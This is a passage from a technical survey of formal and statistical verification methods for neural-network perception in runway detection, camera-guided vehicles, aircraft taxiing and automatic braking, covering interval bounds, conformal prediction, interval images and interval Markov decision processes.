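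The edges can also depend on each other because of the image, for example when a change to the image shifts the whole box sideways. The centre and width constraints capture a pure shift, but they still treat the centre, width and height as independent.

*IoUCert* still needs bounds on the offsets, which it gets from Venus, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It also keeps every candidate box whose confidence could be the highest. If one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be the highest, so the proof must cover both.

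The largest network in the tests was an SSD detector with 11.3 million parameters, tested on runway images of 128 × 128 pixels. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, Brückner and colleagues proved the detector robust on 40 of 50 images and found counterexamples for the other 10. A YOLOv3 detector with 8.7 million parameters was robust on all 50 images at the same setting, and on 42 at 0.3. These changes are much larger than those in the Airbus tests, but the networks differ, and *IoUCert* can split a query when the first bounds fail. The experiments covered brightness, contrast and motion blur, but not independent noise in every pixel.

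Brückner and colleagues also implemented the Airbus IoU bounds in their system. Their own new bounds were more than 50% tighter on average, but the two methods verified about equally well. The tighter bounds reduced splitting but took longer to compute. Exact bounds in the final step therefore matter less when a verifier can search than in the single-pass Airbus analysis.

These networks are still much simpler than the detectors in general use. The conformal prediction study below uses images of 640 × 640 pixels, 25 times as many pixels as the largest in *IoUCert*. To keep the search manageable, Brückner and colleagues replaced max-pooling with averaging, which lowered accuracy slightly. They consider only images with a single object, which avoids the interactions that non-maximum suppression creates between objects. They also say that the attention layers and anchor-free prediction heads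 in newer YOLO models are difficult for current verifiers to handle.

Other recent work reports similar limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a YOLO benchmark that still uses a cut-down YOLOv2 on images of 52 × 52 pixels. According to Brückner and colleagues, earlier YOLO queries in this competition concerned particular anchor boxes instead of the detector's final output. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and datasets.

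Precision can be lost in the requirement as well as in the coordinate bounds, because the requirement can treat linked outputs separately. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies networks that locate several keypoints on an object and states the requirement for all of them jointly. On images with a local occlusion, its method proved 199 of 200 cases, against 95 for an earlier baseline. Under a stricter error limit, it proved 196 of 198 and the baseline proved none. The corner-finding stage of a landing system solves a similar task.

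### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It measures the network's errors on a set of labelled images, then widens new predictions enough to cover most such errors. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to two full detectors, YOLOv5-small and YOLOv6-small, that they had trained on LARD.

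The predicted box should contain the whole runway, because the next stage needs the runway's corners. A high IoU does not ensure this. If the true box is a 10 × 10 square and the predicted box matches it except that its right edge is at 9.9 instead of 10, the IoU is 0.99, but the crop cuts off part of the runway.

The method works as follows:

1. For each calibration image, it measures how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box on each of the four sides.
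2. For each side, it finds a margin large enough for all but a share α/4 of these images.
3. It moves each edge of every new box outwards by that margin.

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.3, the margin for each side of the box is the 926th smallest error on that side. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, each margin is too small with probability at most 0.075. The probability that any of the four is too small is therefore at most 0.3, so the widened box contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α = 0.7. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable.

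At α = 0.3, the boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, slightly more than the guaranteed 70%. The method is conservative because it adds the four failure probabilities as if no two sides failed on the same image. The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels, depending on the detector and whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size.

The original detectors' boxes almost never contained the whole runway. YOLOv5 had an average precision of 96.9%, a score lowered by both missed objects and false alarms. When a detection also had to contain the whole runway, the score fell to 0.8%. Zouzou and colleagues raised this stricter score to 56.9% by adding fixed margins to the boxes, but ordinary average precision fell to 92.7%.

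The 30% error rate is only an illustration. A landing aid would need a far lower rate, which requires wider margins and more data. The margins are finite only if α is at least 4/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had calibrated on all 2,315 of their test images, α could not have gone below about 0.17%, or roughly one image in 580.

An interval proof covers every permitted change to a single image. The conformal guarantee covers new images from the same source as the calibration images, but only on average, so the detector might fail on most images taken in fog and still meet the guarantee if fog is rare. *LARD 2.0* (2026) presents enlarged runway datasets and proposes a score based on the conditions in which a landing system is meant to operate. It notes that conformal guarantees could be added to the score.

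An attacker who alters the images also breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee. Zouzou and colleagues cite work that restores the guarantee under small attacks by using networks whose outputs provably cannot change quickly as the input changes. This method still needs a bound on the network's behaviour, but not an interval for every neuron.

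## Interval images: checking a camera-guided vehicle in a synthetic 3D scene

The proofs for the runway detector each cover one photograph and small changes to its pixels, so they give little assurance about a moving vehicle. When a camera shifts sideways by a few centimetres, the edge of a white line moves across the image, and some pixels change from the brightness of dark road, say 0.2, to that of the line, say 0.9. A robustness query with a radius of 0.01 does not include the shifted image. A radius of 0.7 would include it, but also almost every other image, so no useful network could pass.

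The vehicle may be unsafe even if the network makes a reasonable decision on every image. The network may correct a small steering error in the next frame, or repeat it until the vehicle hits a wall. A closed-loop check must therefore determine whether the vehicle can reach an unsafe position from any allowed start, given that each decision changes what the camera sees next.

### Rendering an interval image

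In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) check the safety of a vehicle in a computer-generated 3D scene made of coloured triangles. The vehicle has one camera, which always points in the same direction, and a convolutional network classifies each picture as "left", "straight" or "right". The vehicle then moves at the fixed velocity assigned to that class for a short period, such as 33 milliseconds, before the camera takes the next picture. A trajectory is safe if it reaches a target region without touching a triangle.

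The start region contains infinitely many positions, and the camera may record a different picture from each. An interval image covers all of them by storing, for each pixel, a lower and an upper bound on red, green and blue. The renderer computes it as follows:

1. For each triangle on its own, it finds every picture of that triangle that the camera can take from the region. For each pixel it records an interval of colours and an interval of depths, where the depth is infinite if the triangle misses the pixel.
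2. For each pixel, it finds the smallest upper depth bound among all triangles.
3. It discards the triangles whose depth interval begins beyond that bound, and takes the smallest colour intervals that cover the rest.

The result is sound because the triangle visible at a pixel is the nearest one there, so its minimum depth cannot exceed another triangle's maximum depth.

In one example, a red triangle stands in front of a green one against a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle's depth lies in [10, 10.5] and the green one's is at least 20, so the pixel is certainly red. At another pixel, near the edges of both triangles, the camera may see red, green or white depending on its position. The depth intervals there are [10, ∞] and [20, ∞], so neither triangle can be ruled out. Each colour channel therefore gets the interval [0, 255], which allows every colour a screen can show, although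 only three are possible.

### What neighbouring pixels lose

Intervals also lose the relationship between the values of neighbouring pixels. Suppose two adjacent pixels, p1 and p2, lie where the road meets the white line, with the road on the left. The edge may fall to the left of both pixels, between them, or to the right of both, so the camera can record only (0.9, 0.9), (0.2, 0.9) or (0.2, 0.2).

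Each pixel has the interval [0.2, 0.9], so the interval image also contains (0.9, 0.2), where the line is to the left of the road, and all the greys in between. A kernel (−1, 1) computes p2 − p1, which is 0 or 0.7 on the real pictures but ranges from −0.7 to 0.7 on the interval image, a looseness of 2. A network that uses the sign of this difference to find the line may then appear to steer the wrong way.

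The problem gets worse the further the edge can move. If it can fall anywhere along a row of ten pixels, the camera can record eleven different rows. Letting each pixel be dark or white independently gives 2^10 = 1,024 rows, most of them striped. Smaller regions help because the edge then crosses fewer pixels.

### From regions to a finite transition system

For each of the three directions, α,β-CROWN checks whether any picture in the interval image leads the network to choose it. For every direction that remains possible, the algorithm moves the whole region by that direction's displacement. The displacement is the same for every position, so the region never grows. The algorithm then computes an interval image for each new region and repeats the process until every branch ends in the target.

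The result is a finite transition system whose states are regions and whose transitions are the directions the network might choose. It is finite because there are only three directions and every step brings the vehicle closer to the target by at least some minimum distance. Every real trajectory follows a path through this system, so if no path touches a triangle, the vehicle is safe from every position in the start region.

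If a path touches a triangle, the collision may be spurious. When the interval image of a region permits both "left" and "right", the algorithm moves the whole region in both directions, although the network may choose left in only one corner. To check a collision, the algorithm traces the colliding part of the region back to the last point where the interval image permitted more than one direction, and computes a new interval image for that part alone.

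If the colliding direction is now impossible, the collision is spurious. If the colliding direction is the only one possible, the algorithm continues tracing back towards the start. Otherwise, it splits the part into small cubes and checks each one.

CamVerif passes any cube still undecided after a fixed number of rounds to an exact method from AirVerif, an earlier tool from the same group. AirVerif divides space into invariant regions, within which the camera always records the same image, and runs the network on each region's image. This fallback makes CamVerif sound and complete, so an "unsafe" result means that a real trajectory in the scene ends in a collision.

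The theorem covers only the given scene, rendered exactly as the algorithm renders it. Nothing in the scene moves or changes colour, and the vehicle never turns its camera. Habeeb and colleagues leave rotation and moving objects to future work.

### Scenes, networks and running times

The experiments used two small networks that take 49 × 49 colour images as input. One steers a quadcopter along a road and has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other steers a warehouse robot along a yellow line and has two of each. The table shows six of the safe scenes. The target was 10.5 metres away in all of them except Buildings, where it was 6.5 metres.

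| Scene | Edges in the scene | Regions examined | Directions ruled out | CamVerif | AirVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| env1 | 36 | 12 | 24 of 36 | 3.4 min | 3.0 min |
| env2 | 39 | 84 | 124 of 252 | 3.2 h | 2.1 min |
| env7 | 636 | 145 | 121 of 435 | 4.8 h | 28 min |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 12 | 23 of 36 | 48 min | no result |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 218 | 81 of 654 | 36 h | no result |
| London 1 | 68,400 | 403 | 0 of 1,209 | 82 h | no result |

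AirVerif produced no result on any of the twelve scenes with more than 700 edges. In Buildings, it took over nine hours to find 22 of the invariant regions for the start region alone, while CamVerif computed the interval image in three minutes. On small scenes, neither tool is consistently faster. In env2, CamVerif had to split regions into 240 pieces to rule out three spurious collisions.

The share of directions ruled out shows how precise the interval images were. In env1, they ruled out 24 of 36 directions over 12 regions. That left 12 directions, and because the network always chooses one, there was exactly one in each region. Every start therefore leads to the same sequence of decisions.

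In London 1, the interval images ruled out nothing. The vehicle is safe there whichever direction the network chooses at each step, so an analysis that ignored the camera would have reached the same result. The largest scenes therefore show that the renderer scales, but they are weak evidence that interval images are precise enough to prove something about a network in such scenes.

The proofs also cover very small start regions, apparently about a cubic centimetre each. In env2, the vehicle was safe from the usual start region but not from a three-centimetre cube. Covering one square metre at a single height would take 10,000 one-centimetre cubes. Distance is another limit. When Habeeb and colleagues moved the target 25.5 metres away in five of the scenes, CamVerif reached no verdict on any of them in 20 hours.

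### TaxiNet and a generative model of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified TaxiNet, a network that helps a taxiing aircraft stay near the centre line of a runway. They had no geometric model of the scene, so they trained another network to imitate the camera.

The images come from a flight simulator, where a camera is mounted on the right wing of a Cessna 208B travelling at 5 metres per second. Each image is cropped and shrunk to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. The network uses these 128 pixel values to estimate the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

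In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator is trained to produce images realistic enough that a second network, trained alongside it, can't tell them from real ones. Katz and colleagues trained a GAN on 10,000 simulator images. Its generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which represent other variation in the image, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 units to copy the generator, because verifiers handle such networks more easily.

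Joining this copy to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which makes splitting the inputs practical. Katz and colleagues divided the values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a zonotope analysis with branch and bound found the smallest and largest steering angles. Applying the equations of motion to this range of angles gives a box of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps the box is a possible successor. The result is again a finite transition system, but it covers the whole state space rather than only the paths from one start region.

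To check whether the aircraft can leave the runway, the algorithm marks every cell beyond the runway's edges, then keeps marking cells that have a marked successor until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway, but for a marked cell the result is inconclusive. All cells on the runway with a reasonably small heading error were unmarked. The marked cells on the runway were near the edges, with the aircraft pointing away from the centre and probably without time to turn.

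A second analysis tracked all starting states within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small area around the centre and no longer changed.

### Assumptions about real images

The two proofs make different assumptions about the real camera. The proof by Habeeb and colleagues covers every image of their synthetic scene and no others, so it does not apply if there is dust on the lens, the light changes or a crate is misplaced. They cite track tests in which most runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and most unsafe simulated runs could be reproduced there. These results support testing in simulation, but they do not extend the proof to the real vehicle.

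The GAN allows many images for each position, which is more realistic. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which models TaxiNet's errors with probabilities, points out that lighting, weather and temporary sensor failures all change the image at a given position. But the GAN learned its variation from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues cut the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator produced artefacts near the ends. This excludes unrealistic images, and possibly some realistic ones, from the proof.

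To measure what the generator misses, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. Most were close, but the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the proof probably does not cover even the training images. Allowing a little noise around each generated image could extend the proof to them, if it still succeeded. They suggest combining the generator with such noise in future work.

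Neither method includes a check during operation. The monitor for the Audi network could at least warn that an image lay outside the proof.

### Dependencies across time

Separate intervals also lose information between time steps. Suppose the steering halves the heading error in each step, so that θ becomes θ − 0.5θ and a heading in [−1°, 1°] ends up in [−0.5°, 0.5°]. If the analysis bounds θ and the correction −0.5θ separately and then adds the intervals, it gets [−1.5°, 1.5°], which is three times too wide and wider than the starting interval. The method of Katz and colleagues has this loss, but small cells limit it.

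Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce this over-approximation by joining the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, so that the analysis accounts for the correction's dependence on the heading. They also unroll several steps of the loop into one larger network. This preserves dependencies between steps, but the verifier has to handle a deeper network.

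### Interval images from photographs

Habeeb and colleagues' method requires someone to build the scene out of triangles. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs, so the scene can be a real place. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute interval images for such scenes in *Abstract Rendering*, using linear bounds inside the renderer. Their method also allows the camera to rotate.

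The renderer sorts the blobs by distance before blending their colours. When the order is uncertain, one blob may have several possible positions, and the analysis can count it more than once. Li and colleagues replace sorting with comparisons between pairs of blobs, which gives the same picture for any fixed camera. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for red at one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575, and the largest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

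On scenes taken from Habeeb and colleagues, the new method was between 1.3 and 17 times faster. Li and colleagues say that it preserves precision, but their measurements support this only for small movements. They measure the average distance between the lower and upper colour of a pixel, which can be at most 1.73. In one scene, with a camera shift of up to 0.01, this distance was 0.07 for the new method and 0.05 for the older one. Doubling the shift raised the new method's distance to 0.24, while the older method's stayed at 0.05.

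For a real garden, a shift of 0.05 along one axis gave an interval image with a width of 1.10, although sampled pictures differed by only 0.08 on average. Such a wide interval image contains almost no information about the garden. The experiments measure only the images, so they do not show whether a proof about a vehicle would succeed.

### Learned cameras with little or no variation

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so their "world model" is a decoder that returns one picture for each state. This makes verification much easier. On four simulated control tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the decoder cannot represent variation in lighting or weather.

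Geng and colleagues also measured where the remaining looseness comes from. For start boxes 1% as wide as the full start region, the camera model and the controller together caused 36% to 62% of the excess width, depending on the task. For boxes 10% as wide, they caused 83% to 96%. The equations of motion caused the rest.

In the same closed loop, plain IBP took about a tenth of a second per box and linear bounds took one or two seconds, but IBP's speed did not make up for its looseness. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, IBP made 132,689 attempts in 800 seconds and settled none of the start region, while linear bounds made 14,481 attempts and settled 73% of it. On a braking task, both methods left almost 90% of the start region unsettled.

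For each undecided box, Geng and colleagues simulate the vehicle from the centre of each possible half and split the box along the variable that changes the controller's actions most. This reduced the unsettled share of the pole-balancing task to 8.2%, compared with 21.9% when they split every variable.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) brings back variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting. Each latent variable has its own interval, so a developer can state which conditions the proof covers. On held-out TaxiNet images, the model had an average error of 0.032, against 0.041 for the GAN copy of the same size. The analysis lets the latent variables change freely at every step, which is sound but adds behaviour, such as the light jumping from one extreme to the other between frames. Separate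 pixel intervals add behaviour in a similar way within one image.

The verifier was tested on an emergency-braking benchmark from Cai and colleagues. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, one network uses a 32 × 32 pixel camera image to estimate the distance, and a second network controls the brakes. The starting distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
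|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions probably have little to do with the camera. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared in this model, so at 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same formula, in just under a third of the starting states the car is too fast and too close for any controller to prevent a collision. Collisions appeared in 35% of the cells, and a cell counts even if only one starting state in it leads to a collision.

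Nearly all the undecided cells in the colour version are ones Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. They also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one. In 10 GPU-hours per estimator, their verifier proved 120 cells with the convolutional estimator and 10 with an attention-based one of the original size, although the attention-based estimator was more than twice as accurate.

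As with the other learned cameras, the proofs hold only for the model's images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulated frames, and no theorem bounds how much those frames differ from a real camera's.

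## Automatic braking with YOLO11: interval probabilities for perception errors

The closed-loop proofs above need a network small enough for a verifier, and a scene or generator to replace the camera. Neither condition holds for a large object detector in ordinary traffic, but an analyst can treat the camera and detector as a black box, count how often they miss an obstacle at each distance, and put an interval around each error probability.

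The intervals around the error probabilities are statistical estimates from a sample of images. Unlike the intervals that IBP computes by abstract interpretation, which are sound by construction, they can miss the true probability if the sample is unlucky. They also apply only to images from the same source as the sample.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another, so the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks the action in each state. In a safety analysis, the choice of action usually represents something the analyst does not know, such as the car's exact position within a one-metre cell, so the analyst looks for the scheduler that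 makes a crash most likely.

An interval MDP gives a range for each probability instead of a number. At every step, an imagined adversary picks the action and also the exact probabilities, which must lie in their intervals and add up to 1. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute the worst case by working backwards from the crash. Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of a crash within k steps from state s. It is 1 in a crash state, and otherwise

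V_{k+1}(s) = max Σ p(s′) V_k(s′),

where the maximum runs over the actions and the permitted probabilities p, and the sum over the possible next states s′. Finding the worst probabilities is easy. The checker gives every next state its lower bound, then hands out what is left, starting with the most dangerous state.

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle with a probability between 0.02 and 0.08 per frame, and the car crashes only if the detector misses it in three frames in a row. The crash probability is then between 0.02³ = 0.000008 and 0.08³ = 0.000512. If the model's distance cells don't determine whether the car has three frames left or two, the worst-case scheduler picks two, and the upper bound rises to 0.08² = 0.0064.

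Intervals lose dependencies here too. The adversary may use a miss probability of 0.08 in one frame and 0.02 in the next, even if the real detector has the same miss probability in both. The maximum probability of a miss followed by a detection is then 0.08 × 0.98 = 0.0784, compared with 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 if the miss probability must be the same in both frames. For three misses in a row, the two maxima are equal because both use 0.08 in every frame.

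### Correlated frames

The bound of 0.000512 holds if the miss probability is at most 0.08 in every frame, whatever happened in the frames before. Independent frames satisfy this condition, but consecutive camera frames show almost the same scene. If low sun hides the obstacle in one frame, it probably hides it in the next.

Suppose the detector still misses 8% of all frames, but after one miss it misses the next frame with probability 0.9. The probability of three misses in a row is then 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648, 127 times the bound. If every miss lasted at least three frames, the probability could reach 0.08. All these detectors have the same per-frame miss rate, so measuring only that rate cannot distinguish them, however many frames the sample contains.

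One remedy is to add the last frame's result to the state and measure the miss probability separately after a detection and after a miss. This needs sequential data, and it still assumes that earlier results don't matter once the last one is known. Without any assumption about correlation, the bound is 0.08, because three misses cannot be more likely than the first miss alone.

### Building a conservative model

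*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies interval MDPs to a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. If the detector reports the obstacle, the braking system computes the time to collision and a warning index, which compares the remaining distance with the braking distance. The car brakes lightly if only one is below its threshold and fully if both are. If the detector reports nothing, the car does not brake in that time step, even if it was braking before. The car is safe if it always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

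The braking rules and the car's motion are known, so a standard method turns them into an MDP, with choices for whatever the division into cells leaves open. The model of the detector comes from recorded pairs of a distance and a result (detected or not):

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the average detection probability.
3. Widen each interval to allow for the change in detection probability within the bin.

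Step 2 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value with a probability at least equal to its confidence level. For an overall confidence of 1 − α with n bins, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − α/n, because the failure probabilities can add up, as in conformal prediction. With 50 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs 99.9%.

One case study, which replaces the detector with a formula, shows why step 3 matters. The detection probability at distance d is 1/(1 + e^((d − 35)/10)), which gives 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 92% at 10 metres. In a bin from 30 to 40 metres, the probability falls from 62% to 38% and averages 50%. More data narrow the confidence interval around 50% until it excludes the true values at both ends of the bin.

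For step 3, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance, to all the data. They take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. In the example the difference is 0.245, so with plenty of data the interval becomes about [0.26, 0.74], which is twice as wide as the true range. More data cannot narrow it. Narrower bins reduce this widening, since the probability changes by only 0.025 across a one-metre bin at 35 metres, but each bin then contains fewer images, which widens the interval from step 2.

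With a confidence of at least 1 − α, the true probability of avoiding a collision then lies between the smallest and largest values that the model checker finds. This theorem assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The confidence level does not account for the chance that this assumption is false. A logistic curve over distance can only rise or only fall, so it would smooth over a dip at one particular distance, for example where the obstacle blends into its background. The theorem also assumes that the detection probability depends only on the current state, which rules out correlated frames.

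### Results for the synthetic detector and YOLO11

The second case study uses a classification version of YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, from about 210 metres away, and collected 181,000 data points. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true crash probability is probably between 62% and 70%.

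This braking system is clearly unsafe, and the experiment tests only whether the model predicts how unsafe it is. The table compares four ways of obtaining the detection probabilities, based on whether the range computed from each contained the safety rate observed in the runs.

| Detection probabilities | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured frequencies only | Much like the next row, with narrower ranges | At no bin width |
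| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Almost the same result as with the true probabilities | Not with small bins |
| Full method | At every bin width | At every bin width |

The logistic curve works well on the synthetic detector because that detector follows a logistic formula. YOLO11 does not follow one, and the curve's own confidence intervals were too narrow for it. The widening applied to them may be larger than necessary, since 70% of it was still enough on the synthetic detector.

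Checking that a range contains the observed rate is a weak test on its own, because a range from 0 to 1 would always pass. Cleaveland and colleagues show their ranges only in plots, and describe the synthetic detector's ranges as quite conservative at larger bin widths.

The confidence intervals also depend on the frames being independent. Each constant-speed run produced about 360 frames, roughly 0.6 metres apart, so a five-metre bin contains eight or nine frames from each of the 500 runs, about 4,300 in total. If the frames from one run always agreed within a bin, the bin would contain only 500 independent observations, and the intervals would have to be about three times as wide.

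### TaxiNet as a table of errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies the black-box approach to a full-size version of the TaxiNet taxiing network, with 24 layers and colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The paper's model divides the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three. It uses a confusion matrix, built from 11,108 test images, that counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true class.

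The matrix for the heading contains 7,035 images in which the aircraft points straight ahead. The network classifies 67.5% of them correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. It classifies 95.7% of left headings correctly, but only 51.6% of right headings. Together with a simple controller and simple equations of motion, these frequencies form a Markov chain. PRISM analyses 30 steps of the chain in less than 0.1 seconds, because the chain's size does not depend on the network or the camera.

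According to the published probabilities, an aircraft that is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead steers right in 27% of steps, mostly because the network reads the heading as left. The aircraft then points right, and if it steers right again, its heading error exceeds the 35-degree limit. This second mistake has a probability of 3.7% in the model. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 1% of exceeding the limit within two steps. However, the model samples each error independently. If a lasting cause, such as a shadow on the taxiway, misleads the network in both frames, the chance could be as high as 27%.

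The same problem affects a safeguard in the study. A set of rules, learned from the activations of the late layers, flags images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The rules reject 17.9% of the test images, which raises accuracy on the rest from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62% to 66% for the position. After a rejection the system takes another picture, up to a limit of ten rejections in a row. If the pictures are independent, ten rejections have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But a dirty lens would affect all ten pictures, so the actual probability could be higher.

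The study also computed confidence intervals for the safety probabilities, but the analysis could not get beyond four steps in two hours, and even that required leaving out every error that never occurred in the test images. For example, none of the 2,101 left headings was read as right, but with that many independent images the true probability of this error could still be about 0.14%. Leaving out these errors made little difference in the one smaller case that could be checked both ways. A formal proof about the network could justify leaving them out. The model has no counterpart to Cleaveland and colleagues' step 3, so it ignores changes in accuracy within each class.

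### Separate models for separate conditions

Lighting is one easily measured cause of correlated errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they build a separate error table for each condition.

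Suppose half the taxiing takes place in the dark and half in bright light. A single table gives an error rate of 27.4%, so the probability of three errors in a row is 2.1%. With separate tables, that probability is 9.8% in the dark and 0.07% in bright light, or 4.9% on average. The single-table estimate is too low because it treats the lighting as random in each frame, although the light hardly changes from one frame to the next.

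Watson and colleagues call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario. They summarise it by a matrix A, which contains the probabilities of moving between safe states over the whole scenario, and a vector b, which contains the probability of failure from each starting state. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

since the system either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second. If a bright stretch has a failure probability of 1% and the following dark stretch 10%, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.9%. Failure probabilities are linear in the starting distribution, so a linear programme can find the worst start among many. Further rules bound the failure probability when nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance.

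An expert has to list the conditions and supply images for each, and the guarantee covers only the listed conditions. The frames within each condition must still be independent.

### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how well an interval MDP from one environment fits another. They first build the model with Clopper–Pearson intervals and use PRISM to compute a lower bound 1 − β on the probability of success. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to compute how likely the new error probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals.

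In the earlier example, the detection probability lies in [0.92, 0.98]. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 frames in a new town. If all detection probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true one lies in the interval is about 18%. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

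Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new environment's probabilities, but they give the adversary more freedom, which lowers the proved success rate.

In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint that it located with noisy measurements. The proved success probability ranged from 69% to 84% over ten starting points, while the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs. Reducing the cell size from 1.0 × 1.0 to 0.5 × 0.5 raised the proved success probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. The 99.98% is higher than all ten earlier values, which also used 0.5 × 0.5 cells, so it was probably computed for a different starting point.

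The confidence that the model still fitted was between 65% and 78% in four tests in an unchanged environment, and 0 in ten clearly changed environments. Peper and colleagues left out the environments in between because they could not label them with certainty, so the test has only been tried on easy cases.

They compute a confidence for each state and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise pull the result down. The median can stay high even if the detector has become much worse in a third of the states, and those could be the ones nearest the obstacle. The theorem covers a more cautious version that uses the lowest confidence of any state.

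In the second experiment, which was closer to real perception, a network estimated the position of a small car from noisy images, and the car had to climb a hill within 200 steps. The model guaranteed a 99.91% probability of success from two starting states. In both, the car was already moving towards the goal at close to its top speed and needed only about four steps to reach it.

### Starting from the safety requirement

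The models above are used to check whether the vehicle is safe given the detector's errors, whereas *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) computes how large an error the requirement allows.

The method divides the vehicle's positions and headings into cells. In each cell, it fits a linear function that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values, which accounts for any constant bias. It then finds the largest circle around this prediction within which every estimate keeps the vehicle's tracking error from growing. A program verifier confirms on the controller's code that the closed loop is safe if all estimates fall inside their circles.

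Suppose a car is y metres to the right of the lane centre, the network estimates this offset as z, and the car moves 0.5z metres to the left. The new offset is y − 0.5z, which is no larger than y in absolute value as long as z lies between 0 and 4y. If the network is right on average, the largest interval centred on y that fits in this range has a radius of y. The estimate may therefore be wrong by up to a metre at an offset of one metre, but by only five centimetres at an offset of five centimetres, and it must be exact at the centre.

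This construction does not guarantee that the network's estimates stay inside the circles, so Hsieh and colleagues measured how often they do. They tested LaneNet, a lane-detection network, on a simulated electric vehicle, and a second network on a robot that drives between rows of crops. With the finest division into cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the circle in several cells. Near the lane centre the share was low, as the calculation above predicts. These low shares matter less because a vehicle near the centre has room for its error to grow. The shares rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

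These shares are not probabilities of safety, because the test images were spread evenly over positions and conditions that a real vehicle encounters unevenly. They also do not measure how often several bad estimates occur in a row. If every estimate stays inside its circle, the proof holds even if the frames are correlated, which none of the probability models can guarantee. The vehicle cannot check whether an estimate is inside its circle while driving, because the circle's centre depends on the vehicle's true position. The monitor on the Audi network does not have this problem because it does not need the true position.
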